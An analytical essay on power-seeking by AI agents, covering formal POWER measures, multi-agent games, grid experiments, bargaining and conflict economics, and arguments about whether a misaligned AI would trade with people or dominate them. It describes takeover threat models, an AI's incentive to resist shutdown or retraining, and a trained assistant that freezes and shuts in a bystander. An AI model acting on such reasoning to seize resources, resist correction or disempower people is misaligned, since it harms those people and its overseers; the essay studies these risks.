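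Gallow's objection is also stronger against predictions of extermination than against predictions of control. Exterminating people closes off every future that has people in it, whereas an agent that could exterminate them but hasn't can still choose a future with or without them. An agent that wants to keep its options open therefore has reason to gain control over people and leave them alive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about nation-states, which seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere, though states have often ruled the neighbours they didn't destroy.

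Adding premises about how people could obstruct an agent may restore the inference from open options to domination, since *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goals.

### Agents close to absolute power

Tarsney offers a different way to connect open options with power over others. He defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, an agent that maximises expected value can't do better than to have absolute power, because it can then choose its favourite outcome. This also deals with the problem of the neighbour's dog, because complete control over the environment includes control over every part of it, while greater control in general need not include any particular part. If the possible outcomes include people obeying or disobeying, an agent with absolute power can make them obey.

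Real agents never have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that coming close to it would be nearly as attractive, because an agent's prospects change only slightly when its set of options changes slightly. An agent might also take large risks to gain absolute power. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0, and it can take a gamble that yields absolute power if it succeeds and the worst outcome if it fails. It should accept any risk of failure below one half if its present prospects are worth 0.5, but only a risk below one in twenty if they are already worth 0.95.

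The result is therefore more alarming when it applies to agents that have a good chance of gaining overwhelming power and would do badly without it. Tarsney thinks that the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking more has significant downsides.

Even absolute power, as he defines it, need not involve dominating anyone. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested another topping, the rest would go along. So each friend has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. Each also has power over the others in Dahl's sense, since a request for anchovies would change what they order. But none of them dominates the others, because any of them could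 stop deferring at any time.

The friends can all have absolute power because each one's power is calculated on the assumption that the others will stay meek. Tarsney thinks that when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of another's. He leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

### An option nobody uses

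Many of the objections so far concern what an agent would want to do to people. Republican philosophers could reply that an agent dominates people if it can interfere with them at will, whatever it wants and whether or not it ever interferes.

This reply makes the link between open options and domination much more direct. If an agent keeps open the option of interfering in people's choices, and nobody can check the agent, then keeping that option open is itself domination. The settler with the gate dominates B for as long as she keeps it, although she has never touched it. This is true even if the agent is entirely benevolent.

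The conclusion that a machine will dominate people is also weaker than the conclusion that it will destroy them. People at the mercy of a kind machine have lost something important, but they may be healthy, prosperous and mostly free to do as they like. Anyone who argues that the machine will destroy them still has to explain why it would.

The reply also depends on two facts that we can't learn from the agent's POWER. One is whether its options include interfering with people. A settler who clears a path to an empty valley keeps more options open without threatening anybody. The other is whether anyone can restrain the agent. Suppose the robot holds the only key to the caretaker's bedroom and could lock him in whenever it liked. If the owners gave the caretaker a spare key, the robot could still reach the same rooms, and its POWER over them would be unchanged, but it could no longer keep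 him prisoner.

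## When one agent's gain is another's loss

A settler can gain POWER by clearing a path to an empty valley, which takes nothing from anyone else, or by seizing a neighbour's site, which reduces the neighbour's POWER. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture assumed that capable agents with different goals would mostly take from one another. Stavrianos, mentored by Turner, tried to prove this as a theorem in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021).

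### POWER with other players

Stavrianos starts with the example of a team project. Each member has her own idea of a good result, and how well she can do depends on her teammates. At best they carry out all her wishes, and at worst they sabotage everything she does. Turner had first thought of measuring an agent's power by that worst case, but teammates rarely try to ruin each other's work. The definition he and Stavrianos settled on takes everyone's strategy as given and measures how well each player could do, on average over her possible goals, by changing only her own action.

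In the formal version, each player learns her own goal and then everyone acts at once. A strategy specifies an action for every goal the player might have, or a probability for each action if she wants to be unpredictable. If σ (sigma) is the full list of strategies, one per player, then:

POWER of player i at σ = the average, over i's goals, of the highest expected reward that any action would give i while the others follow σ

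The game has no present state and no later turns, so the corrections in the single-agent formula aren't needed. Player i's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so a player who overlooks a winning move has as much POWER as one who plays it.

The theorem also uses a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a list of strategies from which no player could do better by changing only her own.

Now suppose the game is constant-sum, so that the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Stavrianos proves that their POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes three steps:

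1. For each goal, a player's best action does at least as well as whatever her strategy prescribes. Her POWER is therefore at least the average reward she actually gets.
2. The rewards the players actually get add up to c, so their POWER adds up to at least c.
3. The two totals are equal only if every player's POWER equals what she actually gets. That means nobody could do better by changing her own action, which is what a Nash equilibrium is.

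### Matching pennies

Ruth and Sam each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, Ruth wins 1 from Sam, and otherwise Sam wins 1 from Ruth. Their rewards always add up to 0. Each has only one goal, so no averaging over goals is needed.

If both show heads, Ruth wins 1 and can do no better, so her POWER is 1. Sam loses 1, but he would have won if he had shown tails, so his POWER is also 1. The sum is 2, even though only one of them can win. Stavrianos explains that the reward Sam lost through his mistake counts twice, because Ruth has it and Sam could have had it.

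If each player shows heads at random half the time, neither can gain by doing anything else, and this is the game's only equilibrium. Each player has a POWER of 0, and so does the pair.

Turner didn't believe the theorem at first, because he expected the sum to be constant however the players behaved. Stavrianos suggests that as a player's strategy improves, her opponents lose chances to profit from her mistakes. In a chess game between two beginners, for example, either could win easily by playing perfectly against the moves the other is actually going to make.

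"Improves" has to mean "becomes harder to exploit", though. Suppose Ruth shows heads 60% of the time and Sam chooses at random. Her POWER is 0 and his is 0.2, because he could win 0.2 a round on average by always showing tails. If he does this, he plays better against Ruth, but she could now beat him every time by showing tails too. Her POWER rises to 1 while his stays at 0.2, so the total rises from 0.2 to 1.2. POWER therefore doesn't always become scarcer when somebody plays more cleverly, and the total reaches its minimum only when nobody can exploit anybody.

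Stavrianos generalizes the theorem into a principle he calls *power-scarcity*, that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. The theorem itself is about the players' total POWER. Away from equilibrium, Ruth and Sam can both gain POWER if both become predictable. At equilibrium, neither can gain any unless the game changes, because a player's reward is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game. Ruth could change the game by, for example, bribing the referee, and her gain would then equal Sam's loss.

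Adam Shimi, a commenter on the post, found the result rather obvious, since a better opponent in a constant-sum game leaves you with less. He became somewhat more interested once he saw that POWER measures what each player could get by changing her action alone, not who will win. Turner replied that he was excited to have proof of something he had believed only intuitively. He thought that in worlds like ours, one person with unaligned goals can gain only so much power before others must lose some.

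The theorem doesn't establish this, because it relies on a strong premise, that the two agents' rewards add up to the same constant, c, in every outcome. Suppose Ruth could have either of two goals, and Sam's goal doesn't depend on hers. Her reward must always be c minus his. His reward is the same whichever goal she has, so hers must be too, and her two goals are really one. In a constant-sum game, then, Ruth's goal can't vary unless Sam's varies with it, so that he always wants the opposite. The theorem applies to agents with opposed goals, not to a machine whose goals are unrelated to ours.

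### When everyone wants the same thing

At the other extreme, Stavrianos suspected that if all players have identical rewards, their total POWER equals the sum of the most POWER each could have. A small game shows that this can fail. Ruth and Sam each choose H or T and always receive the same reward:

| | Sam chooses H | Sam chooses T |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth chooses H** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Ruth chooses T** | 0 each | 1 each |

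If both choose H, each has a POWER of 2, which is the best case. But both choosing T is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 0. In that equilibrium each has a POWER of 1, so the total is 2 instead of 4. Two colleagues are in this position if each uses a clumsy file format because the other does. They have no conflict of interest, but neither can fix the problem by switching alone.

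Two agents can even have more combined POWER when they fail to coordinate. If Ruth chooses H and Sam chooses T, both get nothing. But Sam could get 2 by switching to H, and Ruth could get 1 by switching to T, so their POWER adds up to 3.

A follow-up from June 2021, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats shared goals more carefully and states that it has no clean way to describe them in terms of POWER. It instead compares three totals: what the players get together, the most they could get together, and what they would get if each could separately have her own favourite outcome. Each total is at least as large as the one before it. A gap between the first two is a failure of coordination, and a gap between the last two is a conflict of interest.

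When Ruth and Sam both choose T, the totals are 2, 4 and 4, so the problem is entirely one of coordination. Matching pennies, with totals of 0, 0 and 2, is pure conflict. The distinction is useful, but the follow-up leaves open the question of "how the heck does this all connect back to POWER-scarcity".

Most situations lie between these extremes, and one agent's gain then need not equal another's loss. When the settler seized her neighbour's site, her POWER rose by 1/12 and his fell by 1/6. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) assigns a power of log₂ k to a person who can attain any one of k goals for certain. By that measure, the settler gains about 0.58 and her neighbour loses 1. Both measures have diminishing returns, so an option adds more to the power of someone who has few.

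### A human and an AI on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) describes experiments on what happens between strangers, using two simulated agents that move around a grid. One agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. The state of the world is the pair of squares they occupy.

They trained the human first, finding the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moved at random. They then froze the human's policies and trained the AI to do as well as possible against those policies. The idea is that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed by comparison. Finally, they calculated how well each agent did from every state, averaged over pairs of reward functions.

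Both averages are called POWER, but the human's differs from Stavrianos's measure because the human can't adapt. The human's POWER measures how well habits formed before the AI arrived would serve the human afterwards. A human who could learn again might do considerably better.

They varied how similar the agents' goals were by giving both agents the same reward function with some probability and otherwise drawing the two functions independently. This probability is also the correlation between the agents' rewards. They then checked whether states that gave one agent a lot of POWER also tended to give the other a lot.

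On a grid of nine squares, identical goals made the two agents' POWER identical in every state, because they always received the same reward. The human's POWER was slightly higher when the AI had the central square, with its many options, than when the human did. But when the goals were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5. States that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, although neither had any reason to wish the other harm. This opposition disappeared once the correlation between their goals reached about 0.2, but that figure depends on how the experimenters mixed the two kinds of goal.

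They then moved the agents to a maze of 31 squares and kept the goals independent. In half the runs the agents could pass through each other, and in the other half they could not share a square. These are the correlations between the agents' POWER:

| | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

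When agents could get in each other's way, short-sighted agents were less opposed, because both had less POWER when they were next to each other. Far-sighted agents, however, were more opposed. The AI's POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount rate rose above 0.9.

The agents can pass through each other but still be opposed, because each move the AI makes changes what every square is worth to the human. In a note, Harris and simonsdsuo explain that they drew a separate reward for every *pair* of positions. For example, the human's goal might give a high reward to standing in the corner while the AI is in the centre, and almost none to standing there while the AI is by the wall.

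If each agent cared only about its own position, agents who could overlap would have no effect on each other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on where it stood, so across all pairs of positions the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's would be exactly zero. The negative correlations for overlapping agents therefore depend on giving each agent a random stake in the other's movements. People do care what others do, but not usually about every step. The blocked corridor is better evidence of real competition, because it would hurt a human who cared only about getting out.

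Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. They point out that real rewards are sparser than the uniform ones they used. They also say it would be good news if the opposition turned out to be less robust than they think.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI can also reduce one person's options while trying to increase another's. Some researchers have proposed training assistants to maximise a person's empowerment, the older measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future. Such an assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Earlier work mostly tested this approach with one person at a time, but Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander.

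In their small grid worlds, a user and a bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star, and in some versions they must collect a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so the task isn't competitive. Boxes initially trap the user in a corner. The assistant doesn't know either person's goal. It is rewarded only for the user's empowerment, which is estimated by simulating random moves, or for one of three simpler substitutes, such as the number of squares the user could reach.

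They tried four kinds of assistant:

- one that moves around the grid and can push or pull boxes next to it
- one that can only push them
- one with no body that can move any box
- one with no body that can also freeze the bystander for four turns

All four assistants raised the user's empowerment and lowered the bystander's, whichever measure they maximised. The assistant that could push and pull freed the user by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which shut the bystander in. It could have pulled the box back but never did, because nothing in its reward depended on the bystander. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on, though its reward had no term for freezing anyone.

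In the hallway case, the bystander lost a way out without any benefit to the user, so their interests didn't really conflict. Yang and colleagues note that the assistant would have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box. Such a loss comes from neglect, and an assistant that gave even a little weight to the bystander could avoid it.

To test how robust the effect was, Yang and colleagues moved the key and the star to make 110 versions of the layout where the assistant can push and pull boxes. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, where it kept the assistant from blocking the way with the box. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the walls, the boxes and everyone's starting positions were always the same. The assistant was also maximising a quantity that ignores goals, so moving the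 goals was unlikely to change its behaviour much. The test shows that the effect doesn't depend on what the two people want, but it gives little evidence of how often the effect would occur in other buildings. They acknowledge that the effect needs a bottleneck and that they designed the layouts by hand.

They then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. They had not expected this to fully solve the problem, but it worked better than they predicted. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and showed no significant change in the rest. But at least in this setting, protecting the bystander left the user with significantly less reward than before, while the bystander earned more. The method would also be hard to extend to a crowd, because the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

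*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes interference between agents in its measure of empowerment. It treats an agent's actions as a signal sent to that agent's own future, and everyone else's actions as noise. On this view, people in a crowded station can lower one another's empowerment just by moving about.

### Losing to someone and being ruled by them

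Two agents are *rivals* when one does better only if the other does worse. Chess players are perfect rivals, but the winner does not rule the loser, who is free to leave when the game ends.

The winner had some power over the loser during the game. A player in check must respond to it, when he might otherwise have made a different move, so Dahl's M can be close to 1 for a narrow range of moves. But this isn't domination, because the rules bind both players and either can resign. If a prison governor makes an inmate play chess for his dinner, the governor dominates him even if the inmate wins every game, because the governor can withhold the dinner whenever he likes.

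Domination can also exist without rivalry. Suppose a master and a slave both want to bring in the harvest before it rains, and neither cares about anything else that day. Their rewards are identical, so a table of payoffs for the day's work could be the same as one for two free partners, and would not show that the master is allowed to whip the slave tomorrow.

POWER doesn't measure how much one player can affect another, so several authors have proposed separate measures. Stavrianos's *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* offers a complement to POWER that measures a player's effect on any chosen outcome. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) measures how much one player's payoff would change if another went from wanting the best for her to wanting the worst, as a share of the full range of her possible payoffs. This is closer to power over someone, but rivals also have a lot of it, since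 any chess player can make his opponent win by resigning.

Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, more helpfully distinguish freedom from power over others. They study rules that turn people's stated preferences into outcomes and never reward lying. An agent's *freedom* is the range of results she can get for herself by changing her stated preferences, and her *power over others* is the range of results she can bring about for them.

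Suppose Ann picks one of two bedrooms and Ben gets the other. Her choice gives two possible results for herself and two for Ben, but she can change his room only by changing her own. Economists call a rule *non-bossy* if an agent can change what others get only by changing what she gets. Basteck and Lojkine show that under such a rule, in many settings, an agent's freedom equals her power over others. Now suppose Ann always gets the attic, and her stated preferences decide which of the two bedrooms goes to Ben and which to Carl. She has no freedom in this sense, but she still has power over both of them. This is much more like being in charge than competing with Ben for a room, because Ann gives up nothing by deciding for others.

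They also find that freedom for everyone can conflict with limits on power over others. If people start with claims to rooms and trade them in cycles, everyone has a completely free choice under some combination of the others' preferences, but one person can have the greatest possible influence over another's room. Having people choose in a fixed or nearly fixed order keeps that influence to the minimum that efficiency requires, but it also settles in advance who will have more freedom and who less.

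Even bossiness isn't quite domination, because the household might be able to overrule Ann or change the rule. Republican philosophers would ask whether anyone can check her power. The grid experiments differ on this point too. Agents that pass through each other can only upset each other's plans, but an AI that can shut a human in a corridor can interfere at will, and nothing in the maze stops it. The bystander was at the assistant's mercy from the first step of training, when the assistant could already freeze it but was still acting more or less at random. Training changed how often the assistant froze it.

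## Economic power, exchange and the creation of resources

A landlord and a tenant both gain from a lease, but any cut in the rent leaves the landlord with less money. Economists have studied such mixed cases closely. They use "economic power" to mean at least three things: what a person's money can buy, the ability to keep a price above cost, and control over something that somebody else needs.

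### Coats and bread

*Purchasing power* is what a person's money can buy. A woman who needs one coat has 25 to spend at a shop that sells three, priced at 10, 20 and 40. If the coats' values to her are independent and uniform, and we ignore any use she has for the change, her POWER is 2/3. It would be 3/4 if she had 40, or if the shop cut the price of the most expensive coat to 25. Purchasing power is close to POWER because money helps with many different goals, and because neither measures her power over other people.

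Prices depend on how much money other people have. If every bidder at an auction becomes twice as rich, the winning bid will probably double and the same person will get the painting. Like Hobbes's two men on the rope, the bidders all grow stronger without gaining on each other. POWER treats prices as part of the environment, so it correctly measures a bidder's gain when only that bidder gets richer, but would overstate the gains if they all did.

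*Market power* is a seller's ability to hold a price above the cost of making one more unit, which economists call the marginal cost. The usual measure is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner proposed in 1934:

L = (price − marginal cost) / price

Suppose a valley has one baker. Each loaf costs her 2 to make, and at a price of P the villagers buy 8 − P loaves a day. She earns most by charging 5 and selling three loaves, for a profit of 9, so her index is 0.6. If rival bakers drove the price down to 2, the index would be 0 and the villagers would buy six loaves.

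The baker's market power moves wealth from the villagers to her and destroys some of it. At a price of 2, bread is worth 18 more to the villagers than they pay for it. At a price of 5, this surplus falls to 4.5 while the baker gains 9, so the villagers and the baker together are 4.5 worse off.

A kind baker with no rivals might still charge 2. Her index would then be 0, the same as if she had a dozen competitors. The index is based on the price she charges, so it does not measure her unused power to raise it, much as a record of interference would not show the kind master's power over his slave.

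### Needing what someone else controls

The villagers' real difficulty is that they need bread and can't get it anywhere else. The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, made this kind of need the basis of a theory of power. A person's *dependence* on someone else rises with how much he cares about the goals that person can help or hinder, and falls with how easily he can achieve them elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's premise is that the two are equal:

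A's power over B = B's dependence on A

A builder who badly wants a loan depends on the only bank in town. If a second bank opens, the first loses much of its power over him, although it has as much money as before. Emerson therefore holds that power is a property of relationships and that "X has power" is an empty statement until we specify over whom.

We can express part of this idea by comparing B's POWER with and without A's cooperation. If A controls one of the sites where B could settle, her refusal lowers his POWER by 1/12 if he has three sites and by 1/6 if he has two. He therefore depends more on her when he has fewer alternatives, as in Emerson's theory. The distribution of B's goals represents how much he cares about A's site.

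Emerson disagrees with Hobbes's view that equal powers destroy each other when opposed, because two people who depend heavily on each other can each get the other to do a great deal. He calls the difference between their powers the *power advantage*. One side's advantage is always the other's disadvantage, but both sides' power can rise together if each starts to need the other more.

He lists four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal. The villagers could lose their taste for bread or buy it in the next valley. They could give the baker something she wants from them, such as status. Or they could form a buying club, so that she has nobody else to sell to.

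Emerson distinguishes these from *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. He suggests that this may help explain the submissiveness of people in low castes. The powerful party keeps its power and can make another demand later. Cost reduction resembles Lukes's third dimension of power.

### A singer and a guitarist

A couple offer a singer and a guitarist 100 to play at their wedding, and will hire both or neither. The musicians have to agree on how to divide the fee. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution, which is to choose the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. If the parties care only about money, each gets her outside option plus half of whatever is left:

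Singer's share = a + (T − a − b)/2

Here T is the total, a is the singer's outside option and b is the guitarist's. The guitarist has no other work that night, so b is 0.

| Total fee | Singer's outside option | Singer gets | Guitarist gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 140 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 140 | 80 | 110 | 30 |

A singer and her partner split 100 equally when neither has an outside option. If a restaurant then offers the singer 40 to perform alone that evening, she gets 70 and he gets 30. She never gives him an order and may never perform at the restaurant, but the offer reduces his share by 20.

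This fills part of the gap in the argument from open options to domination. When two parties must agree on how to share something, one party's extra options can leave the other with less, but only some options have this effect. If the singer learned to juggle, she could do more, but her share would stay the same unless somebody would pay her to juggle that night. She doesn't dominate the guitarist, because he can turn her down and is 30 better off than if he had never met her.

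The 70–30 split assumes that the singer automatically gets 40 if the talks fail. In some bargaining models, she gets the 40 only if she breaks off the talks herself. Her threat to leave for 40 is then empty, because she can get 50 by staying, so they still split the fee equally. Economists call this the outside option principle. An outside offer matters only if it beats the 50 she would get anyway, so an offer of 80 would get her exactly 80.

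The singer can also improve her terms by making the guitarist's alternative worse. If she could threaten to spread a rumour that would cost him 20 in lost work, b would be −20, and with her restaurant offer she would get 80 and he would get 20. If the rumour would cost him 70, Nash's solution gives her 105, and he pays 5 to play at the wedding because refusing would cost him 70. Bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. This point is central to an argument about AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026).

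### When there is more to share

If the couple raise the fee to 140 and the singer's outside option is still 40, she gets 90 and the guitarist gets 50, so both gain 20 compared with the 70–30 split. But the same wedding boom may have raised her outside option to 80. In that case she gets 110 and he still gets 30, so the whole increase goes to her. If her outside option had risen to 100, he would get only 20.

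The guitarist's share is (T − a + b)/2, where T is the total, a is the singer's outside option and b is his own. If his outside option doesn't change, he gains only when the total grows by more than the singer's outside option does. Under the outside option principle he does better, getting 60 of the 140 when she has an offer of 80. He would get less than his original 50 only if her offer exceeded 90.

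New resources can help everyone more directly when nobody has to agree on how to divide them. Suppose the two settlers, A and B, build a road that gives each of them a third site that the other cannot reach. Each settler's POWER rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

Both settlers can gain even if the road leads to a single new site with room for only one of them. Suppose they toss a coin when both want it, and the loser can still settle at either of his old sites. Each wants the new site a third of the time, so a settler who wants it gets it with probability 5/6. Each settler's POWER is then about 0.74, almost as high as if he had a new site of his own. The settlers are worse off only if the road also changes what they can do to each other, for example by letting A's armed cousins reach B's farm.

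### Is there a fixed amount of power?

In 1957 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons reviewed *The Power Elite*, in which C. Wright Mills argued that a small circle of corporate, military and political leaders ran the United States. Parsons complained that Mills treated power as a fixed quantity, so that any power one group had was power another group lacked. In Parsons's view, Mills had asked who holds power but neglected how societies produce it and what they use it for.

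In *On the Concept of Political Power* (1963), Parsons compared power to money. Suppose people deposit 100 in a bank, which lends out 80. The depositors still think of the 100 as theirs, and the borrowers have 80 to spend, so the bank has created purchasing power. This works as long as the depositors don't all want their money back at once. Similarly, citizens who trust a government let it make binding commitments that they never specifically approved, and it can then build dams and run schools that none of them could have managed alone. If they lose that trust, the government has to rely on force, as a bank facing a run once had to rely on its gold.

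Anthony Giddens objected in 1968 that Parsons had overlooked the people over whom power is exercised. Parsons counted something as power only if it was legitimate and served collective goals, so under his definition a government isn't using power when it robs its subjects. Lukes made a similar complaint in 1974. Parsons seems right that cooperation can increase what people are able to do, but his critics are right that his definition makes it hard to ask who is harmed by a collective project, such as people whose village is flooded by a dam.

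Michael Mann kept both ideas in the first volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), using two terms from Parsons. *Distributive power* is one person's power over another, and one can have more only if the other has less. *Collective power* is the power people gain over nature or third parties by cooperating. Mann thinks that most social relations involve both. People who pursue a common goal need someone to coordinate them, and that person acquires power over the rest. The rest usually go along because they have no organisation of their own through which to resist.

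An irrigation canal can increase both farmers' collective power over nature and one person's power over the farmers. Suppose a farmer on dry terraces harvests 10 a year. He and his neighbours dig a canal that raises each harvest to 18, and they put one man in charge of the sluice. If the sluice-keeper demands payment for water, the farmer can return to his terraces and harvest 10, so under Nash's solution he keeps 14 and pays 4. After twenty years the terraces have crumbled, and without water the farmer would harvest nothing. The same bargain now leaves him with 9, less than he harvested before the canal. The farmers' collective power over nature has not diminished, but they now depend on the keeper.

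### Making and taking

The agents discussed so far either trade or threaten to walk away. Economists including Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas have modelled agents who can also seize what others produce. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* treats battles, election campaigns, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings as the same general kind of contest, in which each side's share of the prize depends on how much it commits.

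In a simple version, two farmers each have 100 working days. A day of farming produces one sack of grain, and a day of fighting produces nothing. At the end of the season, each farmer takes a share of the total grain equal to his share of the total fighting. If one farmer fought for 60 days and the other for 40, the first would get 60% of the grain.

In equilibrium each farmer fights for 50 days. They grow 100 sacks between them instead of 200, and each gets 50 instead of 100. One more day of fighting would raise a farmer's share by about half a percentage point, which is worth half a sack. But he would also lose his half of the sack he could have grown that day, so he has no reason to fight for more or fewer days.

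The same calculation shows when an agent does better by making resources than by taking them. Making is more attractive if the agent is productive and can keep most of what it makes, and less attractive if there is a lot to seize and seizing it is easy.

Suppose the first farmer gets a better plough and can now grow four sacks a day, while the second still grows one. The first farmer loses more grain than the second for each day he spends fighting, so he fights for about 42 days and the second for about 83. The first ends up with 83 sacks and the second with 167, even though the first is four times as productive. If neither had fought, they would have had 400 and 100. The first farmer could give the second 100 sacks a year in return for peace, which would leave them with 300 and 200. Both would then have more than if they fought, as long as each could trust the other to keep the bargain.

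This result depends on the two being equally good at fighting. If the better farmer could also fight better, he would have less need to give something up for peace.

Peace cannot last in this contest without such a bargain, because if neither farmer fights, one who fights for a single day takes all the grain. Hirshleifer points out that this follows from basing the shares on the *ratio* of the two sides' efforts. If they depend on the *difference* instead, a farmer who doesn't fight still keeps nearly half of the grain against an opponent who fights for one day. Two equally productive farmers will then farm in peace if the first day of fighting would raise a farmer's share by less than a quarter of a percentage point. With 200 sacks to fight over, he would gain less than the half sack he would give up by fighting that day. Fences, courts and police favour farming over fighting because they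 reduce how much grain an extra day of fighting can win.

### Would AI systems trade with people?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems that have their own goals the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think these rights could make trade more attractive than conflict for such systems. At present, an AI company may switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, which gives the system a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein assign a value to each outcome. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

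Enforceable contracts allow many small trades. A trade might give people a vaccine and the AI some computing time, and be worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Both sides then prefer to trade, although a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, saying that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for 0.999 as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is too little. More trades can be enough only if the figure is above 0.9994, which may be realistic in an economy with billions of contracts, where the next trade is only moments away.

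A more serious problem is that the victor gets 5,000 once and the game ends, whereas an AI that had seized the world's resources could go on using them. If it could do more with them alone than by trading, the number of trades would make no difference. The argument therefore assumes that people will continue to have something worth buying.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still trade with AI, even if it becomes better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Suppose an AI's only goal is to discover prime numbers, and it is limited by its supply of chips. Maintaining its own servers would use up chip time, so it hires people, who don't run on chips. If it is limited by energy instead, hiring people is a bad deal, because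 they need energy too. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

Several writers object that comparative advantage was never meant to rule out theft. *Comparative advantage and AI* explains that the theorem compares trading with being left alone, not with killing the other party and taking its property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that, to Europeans, the labour of Native Americans wasn't necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

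Another popular comparison likens humans dealing with AI to ants dealing with humans, since people don't trade with ants. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* replies that the main reason is that we can't talk to them. If we could, we might offer them honey to leave the house. AI systems can talk to us, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. This is a good answer to the comparison, but a householder who could talk to ants might still poison them if poison were cheaper than honey.

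Avoiding war also doesn't guarantee good terms. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each expects 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more, and Nash's solution is 50–50. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it expects 72% from war and people expect 8%, so the same solution gives the AI 82% and people 18%. War would still destroy 20%, so the two sides have the same reason to avoid it, but people have lost most of their share. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that, in its model, people and an AI can't trust each other enough to cooperate unless the AI expects to get less by fighting. Even when that condition holds, people could be left with very little.

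### What an AI would lose without people

Mohseni asks when trade would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. In this model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares only about its own output. People keep some leverage as long as the AI would produce less without them. Suppose they need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before. The AI will agree to leave them that much only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them.

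The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. A system that is ten times as capable produces ten times as much with or without people's help, so losing that help would reduce its output by the same fraction. The relevant factor is how much the system depends on people, as Emerson would expect. Mohseni assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI systems will depend on people less as they become more capable.

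People could also have leverage if they could inflict heavy losses on the AI when talks fail. But if they can destroy only a fixed amount, that loss matters less to the AI as its output grows.

Economic growth could help, because people might need a much smaller share of a richer world. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that people may still not be worth keeping, however little they need. An AI that gains nothing from people and doesn't care about them loses something with every acre it leaves them, provided it has a use for every acre. Mohseni grants that an AI that could get all it wanted without touching what people have would leave them no worse off than before.

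In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) is more optimistic about an AI that wants people's resources and is too strong to punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, each AI has reason to take less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI will tax them instead of stealing everything, because people who lose everything stop producing. An AI that has only one chance to take anything may find little to steal, because people can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless it pays them in advance.

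Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gets 100 this year and 10 every year after if it takes everything, or 40 every year if it taxes moderately. It prefers to tax if its yearly discount rate γ is at least 2/3. Thompson concludes that designing AI systems to be short-sighted could backfire, since a powerful but impatient system would have more reason to plunder.

Thompson's result depends on people remaining useful. If the AI could drive them off their land and mine it for 60 a year with its own machines, stealing would be more profitable at every discount rate. The outcome he describes is also good only compared with extinction. He calls such an AI a "rational autocrat", and it would dominate its subjects even if it taxed them lightly.

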